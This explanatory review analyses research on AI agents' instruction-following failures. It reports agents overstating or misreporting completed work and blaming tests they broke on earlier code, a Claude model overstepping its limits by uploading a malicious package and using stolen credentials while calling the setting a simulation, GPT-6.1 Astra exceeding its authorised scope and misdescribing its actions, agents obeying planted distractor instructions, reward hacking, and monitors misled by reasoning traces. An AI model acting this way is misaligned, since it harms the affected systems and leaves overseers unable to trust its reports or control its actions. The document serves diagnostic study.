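GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks and made the best use of the cue, but it carried out 73% of the distractors it saw. Qwen solved less than half as many Terminal-Bench tasks but resisted about twice as many distractors.

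It's debatable whether a harmless extra action breaks an instruction. Nobody had told the agents not to save the kernel version, and the researchers had deliberately made them depend on text in the same files. Agents were also more likely to carry out a distractor that resembled part of the task. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task but only 50% of those tailored to it. Some of these failures may therefore be reasonable guesses about an incomplete instruction, and so partly specification failures.

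Task Shield, one of the defences that Mavali and colleagues tried, gives some evidence about models' ability. It has the model itself judge whether the instructions it finds serve the user's task. With this defence, GPT-5.4 mini carried out the distractor in 7% of runs instead of 65%, and solved 33% of the tasks instead of 36%. So the model could tell most distractors from cues when the software made it check. Task Shield didn't have this benefit for MiniMax-M2.7 or Qwen, so they may be unable to judge relevance well enough.

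Inability can also make a model look obedient. Agents carried out between 53% and 73% of the distractor requests in command output, source code and data files, but only 11% of those in videos and other media or binary files. Mavali and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't reliably read requests in those formats.

### Requirements the user never wrote down

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, tested almost the opposite skill, which is doing necessary things the user didn't ask for. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

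The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each has five requirements that an agent could work out from the project's files, records or experiments. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them, except in the full condition, where it includes all five. In the partial condition, the system prompt tells the agent to treat the incomplete instruction as evidence of what the user needs. In the literal condition, the system prompt tells the agent to treat the same incomplete instruction as the complete specification. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent's first submission met all five requirements.

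| Model | Full | Partial | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 3.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 10.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The eight strongest models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points when the instruction became partial. In the literal condition, an agent that builds the retry module has done exactly what the prompts asked, so the instruction was at fault. In the partial condition, the system prompt asked the agent to look further, so an agent that never opened the payment logs neglected part of its instructions.

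In the full condition, where the requirements were written down, these models could usually meet them, so a lack of programming skill can't explain most of the drop. But this result doesn't show that the models could have discovered the requirements themselves.

The same gap appeared when the frontier models received feedback. They often didn't infer a rule from a user's complaint, although they could apply it when it was stated. After a failed submission, a simulated user described a visible consequence, such as a customer who had paid twice. The models left 40% of the reported problems unfixed after two more submissions, but they met 84% of those requirements when the full instruction stated them.

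Liu and colleagues also read 100 failed episodes from the partial condition and assigned each a main type of failure.

| What the agent did | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with its own | 25 |
| Ran a check that printed the problem, but never fixed it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
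| Never ran the test that would have revealed the problem | 5 |
| Broke something that had been working | 4 |
| Collapsed, for example by repeating the same tool call | 24 |

The first five rows add up to 72 episodes in which the agent mishandled evidence. These rows describe what went wrong but not why. An agent that sees an error message and doesn't act on it may not understand the message, or training may have rewarded it for submitting quickly.

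The collapses were concentrated in the small open models, Qwen and Gemma, occurring in 14 of their 18 episodes but only 10 of the other 82. These models failed almost everything even with the full instruction, which Liu and colleagues call a capability floor. Comparing conditions below that floor is meaningless. Gemma's score fell by only 1.6 points when the instruction became partial, because it had scored only 1.6 with the full instruction.

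The very low scores may not be entirely due to the models. Qwen3.8-27B met 5.9% of the individual requirements with the partial instruction and 0.6% with the full one, which is odd because more information should help. A mismatch between a model and the test's tools could cause the same endless loops as a lack of ability.

### Finished tasks with broken instructions

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on simulated versions of 35 services, including Gmail and Slack. About half of the 396 tasks come with extra instructions about how the agent should work or communicate. For example, a user asks the agent to answer her husband's email about dinner, and a standing instruction requires it to then text him to check his email. One set of checks covers the final state of the services and the agent's report to the user, and another covers the extra instructions.

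In tasks with extra instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts broke an instruction but passed every other check. These attempts don't need a separate test of task skill, because the agent completed the task in the same run. The figure is a share of failures, not of all attempts, and the task writers added instructions specifically to make a model fail at a job it could otherwise do, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents disobey.

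At least one attempt succeeded on 394 of the 396 tasks, so nearly all of the prompts could be satisfied. When Yang and colleagues repeated a task with the same model and software, the outcome differed in 21.7% of comparisons. Average success was 49.2%, but agents succeeded in all three runs only 32.9% of the time. When an agent succeeded in some runs but not others, it could comply but didn't do so reliably.

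The models also had different weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra broke the fewest instructions about when to ask for clarification, GLM 5.2 broke the fewest about which procedures to follow, and Gemini 3.8 Flash broke the fewest about the order of actions. If following instructions were a single general ability, the same model should have done best in every category.

Some failures depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its system prompt and tools and runs it as an agent. On average, four popular harnesses performed almost the same as a simple loop. But on tasks where the agent had to ask the user for missing information, the OpenHands harness raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7 points. Each comparison used the same model, so a failure that a user blames on the model may come from the harness.

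### When the serving system is at fault

Yang and colleagues discarded and reran attempts that failed because of a temporary fault in the provider's service or their own test system. A user usually can't detect such a fault, because the answer still seems to come from the model.

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic reported that three overlapping infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse. Users had complained about the decline for weeks. The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.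 The third was a compiler bug that could make the system drop the most probable token when choosing the next one.

A user who asked for an answer in English and received Thai characters would have seen what looked like a failure to follow instructions. The model was able to comply, and changing the prompt, the training data or the reward would not have fixed the problem.

Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The bugs affected platforms at different rates, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Specific examples from users helped the engineers isolate the bugs.

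An outside evaluator can look for this kind of problem by regularly running a fixed set of prompts on every platform that offers the model. If compliance suddenly drops on only one platform, the cause is probably in the serving system.

### Agents that overstate their work

Ryan Greenblatt described a more persistent problem in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He had been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects with little supervision, and the agents often skipped parts of the work but reported that they had finished.

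In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but didn't make the program use them. It added no interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the program was running the old code. In its report, the agent described the leftover code as an "additive approach" for compatibility. In another case, a script for setting up new machines printed errors, and the agent said only that the task was done.

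Greenblatt tried to prevent this with a checklist and a rule that the agent could stop only after writing a sentence confirming it had completed everything. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. But when he asked directly whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically said immediately that it hadn't.

He suspects the main cause is reinforcement learning on work that is hard to grade, which would be a case of an incomplete reward. But he inferred this from the behaviour and had no access to the training.

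Greenblatt also warns that his unusual projects probably make the problem more common or more visible, and he didn't measure how often it happened. Other users reported similar experiences in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 would break a test and then call it a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether the test had failed before. Another quoted a physicist who had told Claude to include three kinds of uncertainty in a plot. Claude left out one kind because it looked too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. These reports can't establish a rate, because people with bad experiences are more likely to comment, but they show that the problem wasn't confined to one person's software.

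### Misreporting or misjudging?

A reader on Redwood Research's site asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess its work accurately. Greenblatt says the split between alignment and capability isn't clear in many of his examples. The distinction matters because a model that misrepresents its work needs different training, while one that can't assess its work accurately may need to be more capable or to have someone else check it.

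The agents' admissions suggest that they could recognise unfinished work. However, the wording of "Did you complete the full instructions?" can also prompt the answer no. Greenblatt noticed that asking an agent to look for issues sometimes made it assume that there must be one. A control is missing: asking the same question about finished work. Suppose an agent admits to gaps in 90% of unfinished jobs. If it also reports gaps in 10% of finished jobs, it can tell the two apart fairly well, but if that figure is 85%, it is mostly responding to the wording of the question.

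Even with this control, the question might have made the agent check its work for the first time. The researcher can therefore also give a fresh copy of the same model the original instruction and the finished files, and ask for an ordinary account of what the files do. If the copy reliably mentions the gaps, the model can notice them without a leading question. The researcher must withhold the first agent's report from the copy because Greenblatt found that such write-ups often persuaded reviewing agents that the work was better than it was.

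An agent that simply can't assess its work should err in both directions, sometimes reporting gaps in a job it has finished. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its own work. This suggests a trained tendency to overstate the work, but training could have made the model overconfident, in which case it would be misjudging its work and reporting that judgement honestly.

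The reader's question leaves out a third possibility. An agent that wrongly calls a test failure "pre-existing" may not know that the claim is false, but it could easily find out by running the test on the earlier version of the code. If these false claims disappear when the software forces the agent to run that test first, the agent was able to tell whether the failure was pre-existing but had neglected to check.

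When the question is simply whether the work is complete, misreporting or neglect seems more likely than inability. In the setup example, the error messages were in the agent's own log, and it identified the script's failure when Greenblatt asked about them later. In the LessWrong discussion, an AI company employee who otherwise defended current models said that they generally report their mistakes when asked directly, and Greenblatt agreed. Inability is much more plausible when the question is whether a research result is sound, since human experts can disagree about that too.

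### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Developers can diagnose a failure more fully than users can. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. The test and its instructions were therefore partly to blame, and Anthropic examined whether the models were also at fault.

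In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning trace, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

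Two experiments changed the company's view. In the first, researchers took the output of each of Mythos 5's actions and showed it to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system, so the original hadn't simply been unable to interpret them. In the second, the researchers edited the evidence in the transcript and ran the model again from that point, which is a standard method in model forensics. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

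The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The missing statement of scope therefore explains Opus 4.7's behaviour better than it explains Mythos 5's.

Mythos 5's reasoning trace could also mislead a reader who relied on it alone. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses a language model to review transcripts, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50%.

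Anthropic next looked for what causes biased reasoning, its term for the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing with the task. It found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. The company takes the lack of an increase as a sign that its training didn't directly reward the behaviour. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the overall rate could fall even if the behaviour became more common in a few kinds of task.

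One group of training tasks, set in simulated websites and applications, looks more suspicious. In some of these tasks, a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by inventing data, guessing passwords or bypassing logins, and justified this by writing that the site was only a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of its training episodes and became less common as training went on. In those cases the model was right about the simulation, but Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulated settings may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one.

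The most direct evidence about training comes from a comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 that started from the same checkpoint. One was trained on more "alignment environments", such as an impossible task that rewards the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more usable. A model grader scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10.

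| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| Further training with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |

Anthropic now calls leaving these environments out a mistake. The comparison supports this, since the version with more of them did better from the same starting checkpoint. But that checkpoint already had the biased reasoning, in a worse form than the released model. The missing environments can explain why training didn't remove more of it, but not where it came from.

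Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its training tasks are scored, largely explains why some of its models try to break out of restricted environments more than others. As partial support, it cites a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained to exploit such flaws. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. This kind of training can therefore produce such behaviour, but the result doesn't prove that it did so in Mythos 5.

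An outsider could have repeated some of the prompt experiments, especially since Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, but could not have compared checkpoints or searched the training episodes. Even Anthropic's own search was incomplete at first. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, and the company noticed the fourth only while collecting further transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with it. Outside evaluators usually get far less access.

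### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The public knows much less about why OpenAI cancelled a model in the same month. The company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

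*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) likewise reported that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately.

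These accounts show that OpenAI considered the failures serious enough to cancel a release, but they don't identify the cause. If the tests defined the authorised scope vaguely, some of the failures may have been specification failures. If the scope was clear, the model may have learned from its training examples or reward to put finishing the task ahead of staying within scope. The predecessor scored better, so a limit common to OpenAI's models is unlikely, but that doesn't show that this model could have complied.

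Using the word "deceptive" also assumes an answer to the question that Greenblatt's reader asked. To justify the word, OpenAI would have to show that the model could recognise that its reports were false. To find the cause, it could compare checkpoints from the two models' training to see when the scores began to differ. Only OpenAI has the records to do both.
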